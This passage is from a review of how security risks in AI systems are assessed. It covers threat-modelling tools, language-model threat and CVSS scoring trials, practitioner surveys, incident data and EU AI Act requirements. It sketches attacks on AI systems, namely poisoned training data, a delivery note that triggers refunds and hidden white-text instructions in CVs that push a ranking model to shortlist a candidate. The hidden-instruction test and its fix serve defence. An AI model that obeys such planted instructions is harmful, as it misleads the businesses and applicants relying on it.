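The program also passes likelihoods along the same chains. It raises a threat's likelihood whenever it finds a more likely cause than the current one, and repeats this until no likelihood rises further. Suppose the retailer considers it unlikely that an employee will tamper with the fraud filter's training data, so the whole chain starts with a low rating. The assessor then adds the public returns form, through which a gang could very easily submit false examples. The program raises the rating for the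 training data and passes the increase down the chain to the filter's decisions, so the assessor doesn't have to rework each step.

This rule counts only the most likely cause. If a gang had three independent ways to corrupt the data, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The rule would give 10%, so it could understate the risk to an asset with many minor weaknesses.

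Senior and Taylor classified machine learning models as software processes and training data as data, so Spyderisk's existing threats to processes and data apply to them automatically. They also added accuracy and fairness as properties that a system can lose, and malicious users who alter a model's inputs. The extension covers only machine learning that makes predictions from data, so it would probably not help the retailer find the delivery note that triggers a refund. A reader can trace each threat to a pattern, much as an auditor can trace the formally verified evaluator's verdicts to its rules. Senior and Taylor report no trial with users and no comparison with an expert's list, so the tool's coverage and usability for AI systems are unknown.

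### Where automation saves work

Gadyatskaya, Labunets and Paci, in *Towards Empirical Evaluation of Automated Risk Assessment Methods*, examined how automation affects the features that make a method succeed. Earlier experiments had identified four main features: a clear process, a visual overview of the risks, catalogues of threats and controls, and good software. Assessors also valued help finding threats, easy updating, and diagrams that stay readable as the system grows.

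The researchers compared CORAS, whose users draw their diagrams by hand, with TREsPASS, a semi-automated method. CORAS users had complained that changing an object in one diagram did not update it in the others, and some had switched to another drawing program. TREsPASS users draw one model of the organisation, including its staff and servers. The software generates possible attacks from the model, adds stored data such as the probability that an employee will fall for a phishing email, and identifies the most critical attacks. It recalculates these whenever the model changes.

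Gadyatskaya and colleagues analysed the design of TREsPASS and concluded that automation helps to find threats, update an assessment and handle large systems. Nobody had yet run a controlled experiment with TREsPASS, so they could not say whether newcomers would find the process clear or the software good.

Automation also creates work, because someone has to fill the knowledge base and draw a model of the organisation. The researchers were unsure whether people could keep track of a very detailed model. They also warned that automation could remove the conversations in which managers and security staff assess a system together and learn how the others see it. A manager who only receives a finished list may not understand or trust it.

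### Four tools that users judged

Language models reduce the drawing work because they can start from an existing diagram or a plain description. JP Morgan Chase developed one such tool, Auspex, for its own threat modellers (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025). Auspex turns a system diagram into a written description, then uses prompts containing the bank's working knowledge to list threats and label them by STRIDE type. This takes minutes, compared with weeks or months for the bank's manual process.

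*From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk* (Huang, Poskitt and Shar, 2026) presents ASTRAL, a risk assessment tool for physical systems with incomplete documentation. A language model fills gaps in the system diagram and lists threats and attack routes, and a network of linked probabilities turns these into a risk score.

Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, tested a model on a project to build autonomous forestry machines. They gave it access to 33 documents, including a railway risk assessment, and used it to draft an assessment of the project.

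*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that helps people assess new AI products. The tool searches 2,034 past AI incidents for relevant ones and adds scenarios, risk ratings and possible controls. It covers harm in general, not just attacks.

| Tool | System assessed | Did it contain AI? | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auspex | Eight banking systems | Not stated | Eight experts, one per system | 85 of 246 threats were false positives |
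| ASTRAL | One physical system | No AI described | 14 senior practitioners | Usefulness 4.64 out of 5, trustworthiness 4.00 |
| Forestry tool | Autonomous machines | Yes | 12 safety and security experts | Ten would use it, but none found its draft trustworthy |
| RiskLens | AI products | Yes | 21 students and researchers | Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures |

None of these trials compared people with and without the tool. In the Auspex trial, each expert had already modelled the same system by hand, but Crossman and colleagues did not use those models as a standard because the experts' practices varied too much. The trial therefore measured what share of the threats Auspex produced were wrong (about 35%), but not how many real threats it missed. Auspex produced about 20 acceptable threats per system on average. Whether that is a good result depends on how many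 the expert had found, since 20 would be impressive against 22 but poor against 80.

The ASTRAL ratings are weaker evidence. The participants came from the first author's professional network and saw a demonstration before trying the tool. Huang, Poskitt and Shar acknowledge that they measured perceived usefulness and trust, not accuracy or completeness.

In the forestry study, ten of the 12 experts would use the tool in their work, mostly as an assistant, even though eight found inaccuracies in the draft and nine found information missing. Some of the risk figures also looked arbitrary. The study used Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, because the project could run it on its own computers without sending confidential data elsewhere. Current models would probably write a much better draft, but an organisation with similar confidentiality rules might not be able to use the strongest ones.

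In the RiskLens study, participants made a plan for assessing a product, used RiskLens, revised the plan and rated both versions. One participant said the incidents had replaced a "gut feeling" with reasons for a rating, which would improve traceability. But people who spend a long session thinking about a plan will probably prefer the later version even without RiskLens, and no independent judge compared the two versions.

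Tang and colleagues tested the part of RiskLens that ranks incidents against a baseline, a simple text comparison, and GPT-4o preferred RiskLens's choices in 212 of 246 cases (86%). However, GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the ranking, so the test partly measured how well the ranking had learned GPT-4o's preferences. GPT-4o and a researcher agreed on 86% of a sample of 50 cases. The preference rate rose to 91% after the team added 13 features based on participants' comments, but the two rates aren't comparable because the team had also changed the judging criteria in line with those comments.

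### Trials with known answers

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* compares the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which applies a fixed knowledge base of STRIDE-based rules to a diagram, with ThreMoLIA, the researchers' own tool, which uses the language model GPT-5. They tried both on a cloud application and on a banking application with an AI customer-support function. The two applications contain 70 deliberate weaknesses.

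ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 weaknesses (93%), and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). Microsoft's tool missed all ten weaknesses in the AI function, but its lack of rules about AI explains only part of the difference, because ThreMoLIA also covered more of the other 60 weaknesses (55, compared with 39).

ThreMoLIA's best results for the bank also came from giving it extra documents and merging two sets of output. With only the diagrams, it covered 53 of the 70 weaknesses, which is a fairer figure to compare with Microsoft's 39. The researchers ran each configuration three times and aggregated the results without explaining how, so a single run might find fewer weaknesses.

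The researchers did not count irrelevant threats, so the scores measure only coverage. The weaknesses are also the kind that security courses teach. The researchers renamed both applications to stop GPT-5 from recalling published material about them, but a model trained on many descriptions of common flaws still has an advantage.

Language models did worse when researchers compared them with human assessors. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with four baselines representing novice and expert assessors. The threat models covered two applications that use biometric authentication. The tools performed poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three language models on 24 system descriptions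 with 745 known threats. The models quickly found plausible threats, including some not among the known ones, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of experts' work.

One possible explanation is that experts find threats that depend on how a particular organisation works, while the test applications contain standard flaws. The studies also used different models and different ways of matching threats. Mollaeefar and colleagues used software to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same threat, and it could have missed matches with unusual wording. They found that the prompting method affected performance about as much as the model's reasoning ability, so switching to a newer model may not be enough to close the gap.

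### Language models as CVSS raters

The largest trial tested severity scoring. In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the descriptions of more than 31,000 published vulnerabilities, which were not specific to AI systems. The models had to choose the eight ratings that determine each vulnerability's CVSS 3.1 base score. The researchers compared these choices with the published ratings and with a baseline that always picks the most common answer.

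GPT-5 did best, matching 79% of the ratings, compared with 57% for the baseline. Its advantage varied widely. It was right about the effect on availability 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the baseline, but it was right about attack complexity 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the baseline.

A score requires all eight ratings. At 79% accuracy per rating, GPT-5 would get all eight right for only about 15% of vulnerabilities if its errors were independent. The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to cluster in badly described vulnerabilities.

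The researchers trained further programs to combine the six models' answers, but this raised average accuracy on a test sample only from 78.6% to 79.5%. The models made many of the same mistakes. All six were wrong about availability for 28.7% of vulnerabilities. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened for only about 0.4%. GPT-5 was wrong in 32% of cases, and in about nine in ten of those the other five models were all wrong too. An assessor who asks a second model for confirmation may therefore get the same wrong answer.

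Jafarikhah and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to the vulnerability descriptions, which often omit details such as the privileges an attacker needs. A better model cannot recover a fact that is missing from its input, although it could point out the gap. Some apparent errors may instead be mistakes in the published ratings, since people who score vulnerabilities often disagree with each other and with their own earlier scores.

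### Plausible errors and changing answers

A fluently written assessment can still be poor. Huang, Poskitt and Shar used a language model to rate the coherence of ASTRAL's system descriptions from 1 to 5. When they switched off the checks on the tool's output, the average rating rose slightly for all three systems they tested, for example from 4.85 to 4.89 for a municipal heating system. Yet without those checks, ASTRAL could not produce a usable model of the attacks on any of the systems.

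In the same experiment, ASTRAL identified an average of 5.1 valid trust boundaries in the heating system over ten runs with the same diagram, prompts and settings, with a standard deviation of 1.3. One run might therefore find four boundaries and another six, so an assessor who looks for attacks at each boundary would examine different places depending on the run. Changing a setting that controls randomness raised the average to 7.5. Huang, Poskitt and Shar interpret the increase as the model finding boundaries it had missed, but they had no correct list to check the extra ones against.

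ASTRAL's risk score does not show this variation. For the heating system, the tool multiplied a 0.3404 probability of a successful attack by a 0.6204 probability of severe impact to get 21.12%. The multiplication is easy to check, but the experiment did not measure how much the score changes between runs. Some participants noticed inconsistent results when using the tool.

To handle variation between answers, Gültekin and colleagues ran each prompt five times and chose the most representative answer. This is reasonable in a study, but an assessor who runs a prompt only once may get a less representative answer. A tool such as Spyderisk avoids this variation for a given drawing of a system, though two people may still draw the same system differently.

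Using language models to judge the output makes large tests practical, but the judges may repeat the errors of the model that produced it. *ThreatForest* (2026) evaluates a tool that generates attack trees, using a panel of language models and a verifier that challenges their ratings. A judge from a different model family gave ratings within one level of the panel's on 97.6% of the graded judgements. The paper warns that the judges may share the generator's blind spots, and the overlapping errors in the CVSS trial suggest that even a judge from a different family may not be independent enough.

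### Who checks the output

In the Auspex trial, even experts may not have checked everything. Crossman and colleagues asked them to correct the labels on each threat, but for seven of the eight systems the experts changed no STRIDE labels. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts saw no need to. But the experts had dismissed about a third of the threats as false, and they may have left some labels alone because correcting them did not seem worth the trouble. The ASTRAL study did not record how its participants used the tool, so it cannot show whether they checked any results before rating them trustworthy.

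Checking the output takes up some of the time that automation saves, but probably not all of it. Auspex produced about 31 threats per system, of which about 20 were acceptable. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each one, checking takes about five hours, or 15 minutes per acceptable threat. The students who used STRIDE by hand needed about 33 minutes to find each correct threat, not counting the write-up. Checking would take longer than the manual work only if each suggestion needed more than about 22 minutes. The comparison is rough because the people and systems were different.

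Checking a model's list of threats can remove false ones but does not reveal missing ones. In the forestry study, nine of the 12 experts saw value in having the model criticise an assessment that people had already written. An assessor who works this way forms an independent view first, then uses the model to look for gaps. This takes longer than editing a model's draft, but a threat is missed only if both the assessor and the model overlook it. None of these trials compared the two approaches.

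## Surveys, interviews and case studies inside organisations

In most of these trials, participants used a method once, because researchers had asked them to. In a company, someone has to set aside time to use the method, and developers have to act on the threats identified. In a case study from July 2026, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three methods for AI systems to a small company's product and asked its developers whether they could work with the methods.

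### Three methods at a small company

The company's system reads e-mails and PDF attachments from customers and produces a market report for each customer. Its three AI components use language models from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The full data flow diagram contains 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities. The researchers analysed only the four processes they counted as relying on AI, together with the data flowing in and out of them.

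The researchers chose the methods after a quick literature search in June 2025 that found 337 papers, eight of which passed screening. They picked Ericsson's framework for AI as a service, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI. They carried out all three analyses themselves and compared the results with the 2025 edition of the OWASP list. One of the list's ten categories, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system.

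| OWASP category (2025) | Ericsson's framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
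| Misinformation | No | No | No |

Ericsson's framework therefore covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four. Two of the categories that all three missed, excessive agency and supply chain risks, are third and fourth on OWASP's current list. Both could plausibly affect this company. If the component that reads e-mails could also edit customer records, a badly worded message might overwrite one. The company also depends on a model that its supplier can change. None of the methods has diagram symbols or a threat list for components such as third-party machine learning libraries, so none prompts the assessor to consider them.

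Counting categories is a crude way to measure coverage, because a single threat is enough for a category to count as covered. It also hides differences in detail. Using ADMIn, the researchers recorded information disclosure at three outgoing data flows. Using ThreatFinderAI, they recorded it at the same three flows and at all four processes, although some of those entries may describe the same problem twice. They assigned a category only when the match was clear, so the counts may be slightly too low. One research team did all the work, so the study cannot show whether other assessors would have found the same threats.

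### What the developers made of the results

Seven of the company's developers read a report on the three methods and rated each method on seven criteria, using a six-point scale. They judged whether it found important threats, threats specific to generative AI, threats they would otherwise have missed, and socio-technical threats, such as people relying too much on a model's output. They also judged how clear its countermeasures were, how much effort regular use would take and how well it would fit their existing work.

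ThreatFinderAI had the best average on all seven, including effort. All three methods scored lowest on socio-technical threats.

The method with the broadest coverage also seemed the least work to the developers, but they had only read about the methods, so this is weak evidence that there is no trade-off. The researchers had drawn the special diagram that ThreatFinderAI needs and matched its output to the original diagram, so the developers were guessing how much effort these steps take. In the earlier workshop, people who had used ThreatFinderAI rated its usability below average. The report also told the developers how many OWASP categories each method had reached, so their opinion of how well the methods found threats is not independent evidence of coverage.

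The developers learned something about their own product. They most valued the warnings about prompt injection, data poisoning and leaks of sensitive information, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". The company would not have received the prompt injection warning if it had used only Ericsson's framework.

The developers said that before they could adopt a method, they would need templates such as checklists, a short training session, a link to the ticket system in which they track their tasks, and clarity about who is responsible for what. Threats listed in a report can go unread, so it could help to record them as tickets, which have owners and stay open until someone closes them. None of these requests would require a method to find fewer threats, so a company might be able to make a method more usable without making it less rigorous, although nobody has yet tested this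 at the company studied.

### How practitioners treat attacks on machine learning

The developers' surprise at prompt injection is consistent with earlier findings. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations that used machine learning, most of them in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. All 28 said the security of their AI systems mattered, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst was far more worried about phishing and malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

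Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, apparently by counting three government bodies that had not answered properly.

Many of the security analysts assumed that popular machine learning toolkits, or the cloud companies that supplied their models, had already dealt with such attacks. The small company in the 2026 case study also depends on a supplier, and none of the three methods would have led it to question that assumption.

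In the interviews, which took place before today's chatbots existed, ten organisations named data poisoning as the attack that would hurt them most and six named model theft. Prompt injection was not among the choices.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked on AI in industry about what outsiders could access (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2023). About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. The most common arrangement, at 33%, was to let outsiders query the model and see its answers, but not the training data or the model itself.

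The researchers compared these answers with the assumptions in published attacks. Of 16 papers on data poisoning in an earlier review, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. Fewer than 11% of the practitioners took between 10% and 30% of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Research on model theft mostly assumed between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only about 12% of practitioners set a limit in that range. Others allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.

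An assessor who takes likelihoods from research papers may therefore overestimate some of them. Asking who can query the model, and how often, takes a minute and could rule out several items in a catalogue. It could also show that an attack is more feasible than usual, for example at the retailer, if its public assistant has no query limit. Grosse and colleagues still found that every type of attack they examined was possible at some organisations. They also found that 48% of respondents adapted models from third parties, which gives an attacker a way in without touching the company's own data.

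This survey is also becoming out of date. It excluded people who worked only with services such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies that buy access to a language model instead of training one.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) is more recent but draws on a survey of only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in their machine learning projects. Respondents with a security background tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, but the researchers found no such link for a machine learning background.

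The evidence for that contrast is weak. The p-value for work experience in security was 0.035, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05, while the p-value for work experience in machine learning was 0.056, above it. With 12 people, the difference between those two results means very little. The researchers also ran six such tests, and a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the threshold to about 0.008. Only one result, on privacy, would pass. The finding is plausible and would be a reason to include a security specialist when data scientists assess their own model, but it needs to be tested in a much larger survey.

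### How many organisations assess their AI tools

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations reported having a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37% a year earlier. In the 2026 survey, 40% of all organisations reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them only once, and about a third had no process.

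Respondents to this survey could answer "yes" whether their assessment was a one-page form or a month of attacks by a red team, so the increase shows that assessment is becoming more common, but not necessarily more rigorous. The 24% who assess a tool only once may also be relying on outdated results.

IBM's yearly report on data breaches suggests the opposite trend. The share of organisations that required IT approval before anyone deployed AI fell from 45% in 2025 to 38% in 2026, according to Security Management's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026). Only 19% coordinated the work of their governance and security teams. The two surveys used different questions and samples, and every organisation in IBM's sample had suffered a breach. Both trends could be real, since a company can assess the tools it buys while its staff adopt others without asking.

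Surveys also provide little evidence about what happens after an organisation adopts a method. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how companies handle concerns such as fairness, privacy, safety and security in AI. Deng and colleagues found that companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines, but these often fit poorly with particular products and daily work, and staff lack training and support. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues call for more research that follows organisations over time.

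### A trial in New York with follow-up

One of the few such studies concerns ordinary computer systems rather than AI. In 2017, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's networks, and reported the results in *The Battle for New York*. Twenty-five people, more than a third of the workforce, completed the study, and none had used a threat modelling method before.

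Participants learned a method from military planning called Center of Gravity. Each person writes down the goal of their work and the assets that support it, then picks the one asset on which all the others depend. They work out what that asset does, what it needs, what could leave those needs unmet and who could exploit that. Finally, they plan a defence. A network administrator might choose a firewall as the central asset, while someone in a support role might choose an informal agreement with the police.

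Participants had an hour of training, then an hour-long individual session in which they applied the method to their own jobs. The analysis took 37 minutes on average. Two of the organisation's leaders reviewed the results and judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats, but that only 16 were detailed enough to carry out straight away. The participants proposed 147 measures in total. By their own account, 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences and the rest were already in place.

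| When | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Straight after the session | 23 of 25 found the method useful for their daily work |
| After 30 days | 24 found it useful, 20 had made its ideas part of their routine and 21 had carried out at least one measure |
| After 120 days | Eight new types of control were in place |

At least four people therefore found the method useful after a month but were not using it. Of the five who had not adopted it, four said they were too busy with urgent tasks and one wanted more training. A questionnaire on the day of the training could not have revealed this, because urgent tasks had not yet kept anyone from using the method.

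Follow-up is better evidence of usability than stated intention, because saying that one would use a method takes no effort and is a polite answer to the researcher who has just taught it. Most of the experts in the forestry study said they would use the tool, but nobody checked later whether they did. Stevens and colleagues waited 30 days before sending an anonymous survey, but the answers were still self-reports. The controls are stronger evidence, because an organisation has to spend time and money to keep them running.

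The controls included monthly checks of who can access which files and a rule that two people must approve changes to access lists. These controls show that the assessments' results lasted for 120 days. The researchers do not report how many people were still using the method itself by then, so the evidence of its continued use ends at 30 days.

Continued use does not prove that people understand a method. After 30 days, only 13 of the 25 could pick out a "critical capability", one of the method's central terms, from three answers. About eight would have been right by guessing. An organisation might also keep using a poor method because a customer demands it, so continued use does not prove rigour either.

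The setting was also favourable. Participants were volunteers, their leaders supported the project, and an experienced instructor sat with each of them. A six-person firm that downloads a template would have none of these advantages.

### Do better assessments lead to fewer incidents?

Stevens and colleagues came closer than most to answering this question because they also examined the organisation's security logs. Over the 120 days, new monitoring software on 1,331 machines detected 541 intrusion attempts, and staff were able to respond to them. A second login step stopped attackers from taking over five privileged accounts. Outside security researchers invited to test a public website for 24 hours found three previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the city then fixed.

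These are real benefits, but the study had no comparison group. The city might have added a second login step anyway, particularly as it reorganised its cybersecurity division partway through the study. The attempts that staff detected would also not necessarily have caused harm if they had been missed. The lead engineer for the monitoring software said only that all 541 could have led to a successful attack or an outage.

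Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a larger before-and-after comparison from Microsoft, where they worked. In the early 2000s Microsoft introduced the Security Development Lifecycle, a set of software development practices that includes threat modelling. Windows Vista had 45% fewer reported vulnerabilities than its predecessor, Windows XP, and SQL Server 2005 had 91% fewer than SQL Server 2000. Threat modelling may have contributed to these reductions, but so may any of the other practices, and the products themselves had changed. The figures also don't show whether attacks became less common.

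Nobody seems to have shown that organisations with better assessments of their AI systems suffer fewer incidents, though breach surveys can give that impression. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of the organisations it studied had experienced breaches of AI models or applications, and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. According to Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*, more than three quarters of the breached organisations in the same report had not tested their models against attacks.

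Those percentages mean little without a comparison. If 97% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked access controls, the missing controls would not help to explain the breaches. IBM's newer report, *AI-powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), has the same gap because all 602 organisations in its sample had suffered a breach.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites IBM's finding that incidents involving organisations' own AI models rose from 13% to 21% of all breaches in a year. Over roughly the same period, the share of organisations that assess AI tools rose sharply in the World Economic Forum's survey. Organisations were using more AI, which gave them more systems to assess and exposed more targets to attackers, so the assessments probably did not cause the breaches.

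A proper study would rate the quality of organisations' assessments first and count their incidents afterwards. It would have to be large. Suppose 10% of organisations with poor assessments have a serious AI incident each year, and good assessments halve that to 5%. Researchers would need about 435 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

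Such studies would also have to account for careful organisations noticing more incidents. Before the New York assessments, nobody was monitoring the 1,331 machines, so the records would have shown few or no intrusion attempts. Afterwards they showed 541. A study that only counted recorded incidents could conclude that threat modelling had made the city less secure.

### What incident reports reveal about a missed threat

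Incident reports can still help check individual assessments. Suppose a fraudster uses a delivery note to extract refunds from the retailer's assistant. The assessor may never have thought of prompt injection, or may have listed it but rated it too low. Managers may have read an accurate rating and accepted the risk. Or the assessment may have relied on a refund cap that someone later switched off. The assessment lacked coverage only if the assessor never thought of prompt injection, and nobody can tell which case applies without the original assessment.

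Assessments are rarely public, so researchers have looked for substitutes. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used the risk warnings that companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish for investors. They matched 1,901 AI incidents to the warnings the companies involved published before and after each one, using 24 broad types of risk. Half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing.

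The share was between 30% and 42% for incidents involving security vulnerabilities and 100% for harm to the supply of reliable information. Much of this variation arises because the law requires companies to warn of risks that matter to investors. The study measures gaps in public warnings rather than in security assessments, since a company's security team may have thoroughly assessed a threat that does not appear in the filing.

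It does illustrate a problem that would affect any study of this kind. The share of incidents whose type companies did not mention fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies began to warn about more types of risk. They may have become better at foreseeing trouble, or they may just have made their lists longer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite older research in which companies' warnings about cybersecurity were associated with later breaches. The association weakened after US regulators issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

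Incident records are also incomplete. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents, and the databases depend on media coverage, which favours large companies and the English-speaking world. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), journalists, users and researchers submit the entries in one of these databases, the AI Incident Database, which covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation as well as attacks. Private breach records have similar gaps. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that Verizon's large annual collection contains only incidents that someone reported and investigated, and over-represents larger organisations.

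Some incidents go unrecorded because the people involved do not consider them serious. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) reports on interviews with staff at organisations that run critical infrastructure. Interviewees most often described incidents in which employees uploaded internal material to public AI tools. Several thought these uploads did little harm, one calling them "real benign stuff", and several organisations treated them as a training issue. An assessor who relied on formal incident reports to estimate the likelihood of data leaks would miss most of these uploads.

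An absence of reported attacks is poor evidence that an assessment was right, but a report of an actual attack is much better evidence that a threat deserves attention.

Wider sharing would help with some of this. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in AI and security what the field most needs. Sharing information about incidents came second in importance, and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems came seventh. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell related services. An organisation can start on its own by filing each incident report with the assessment in force at the time and noting whether the assessor had missed the threat, underrated it or warned of it without effect.

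## Laws, standards and audits: what compliance asks for and what it shows

Many organisations have a security risk assessment on file because a law, a standard or a customer's contract requires one. How much the assessment proves depends on the wording of the requirement and on whether anyone checks the assessment against the system.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed security requirements only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or denies people loans. The online retailer's refund assistant would probably fall outside this class, even if it could lose a lot of money. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

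As of December 2026, these requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

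Article 9, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, take measures against them and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The provider must repeat this process throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. The article does not specify a technique, so a provider could use STRIDE, a risk matrix or a simulation. It also does not cover purely commercial losses. A provider whose model would cost £10 million to replace need not consider its theft under Article 9 unless the theft could also endanger people or their rights.

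Article 15 prescribes a result: the system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must withstand outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention prompt injection, but it fits the description of inputs designed to make the model err.

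Under Annex IV, the provider must document the system's architecture, risk management, cybersecurity measures and testing, and must include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Small companies may provide this information in a simplified form.

Harmonised standards should eventually make these duties more specific. The law presumes that a system conforming to these European standards meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A provider preparing for Article 15 therefore has no harmonised standard specifying which attacks to test or how many may succeed.

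### Voluntary frameworks and standards

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups its recommendations under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most recommendations describe an outcome, for example that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. The organisation chooses how to do this and what counts as good enough.

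ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. The organisation must define a process for assessing risks, apply it at planned intervals and after significant changes, and keep records. Independent bodies can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers the management system and does not show that any particular chatbot is secure.

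The standard also requires a process that can produce consistent, valid and comparable results when repeated. This is hard to achieve, since even experienced CVSS users often contradict their own earlier scores. An auditor who checks only for a written procedure and complete records does not test whether two assessors would reach the same verdict.

ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, offers guidance on managing AI risks. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and lists sources of risk particular to AI. It sets no requirements, so organisations cannot be certified for following it.

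The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest to describing a security assessment. Its 13 principles are voluntary. Under the code, developers and operators should model threats, including AI-specific ones such as data poisoning, and review the results regularly. Developers should also test models and systems before release, preferably with independent testers. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and then a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard is not harmonised under the AI Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act.

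| Document | Is it binding? | What it mainly prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | A process, with no set technique |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, from the same dates | A result, with no set threshold |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Yes, from the same dates | A record |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Results, with optional suggestions for reaching them |
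| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only for certification or under a contract | A process and a record |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No | Advice on method |
| British code and EN 304 223 | Not by themselves, but a contract can require them | Activities, including threat modelling and testing |

None of these documents requires a particular way of finding threats or calculating risk, so two organisations can both comply after doing very different amounts of work.

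### One requirement, two files

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. An applicant could add a line in white text telling the model to put this candidate first. Article 15 will require the software to resist this.

The company could write half a page in an afternoon, arguing that the residual risk is low because its developers have considered prompt injection, the supplier of the language model filters malicious instructions, and a recruiter makes the final decision. Every statement in it may be true.

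The company could instead run a test. It first decides that hidden instructions may move no more than 1% of rejected applicants onto the shortlist. Testers then take 300 CVs that the software has rejected, add a hidden instruction to each and resubmit them. They also resubmit unaltered copies, in case the rankings vary by themselves. The software fails because 12 of the altered CVs (4%) reach the shortlist, while none of the unaltered copies do.

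The developers then make the software read an image of each page, so that it receives only text a recruiter could see. In a second test with 300 new CVs, no hidden instruction works. The true success rate may still be above zero, but if it were 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1% for instructions like those it tried, but an applicant might instead write an instruction in visible text that looks like part of a job description.

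Both files address the same requirement, but only the second could have revealed that the software was failing. The half-page would be weak evidence of compliance with the AI Act, since Article 9 requires metrics set in advance and Annex IV requires signed test reports. A determined provider could still produce something almost as thin by testing the software's accuracy thoroughly, filing those reports, and only listing its security measures. It could also set the threshold for hidden instructions at 10% instead of 1%. Providers of recruitment software normally check their own conformity before launch, so an outsider may not read the file until an authority asks for it.

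### Budgets, deadlines and targets

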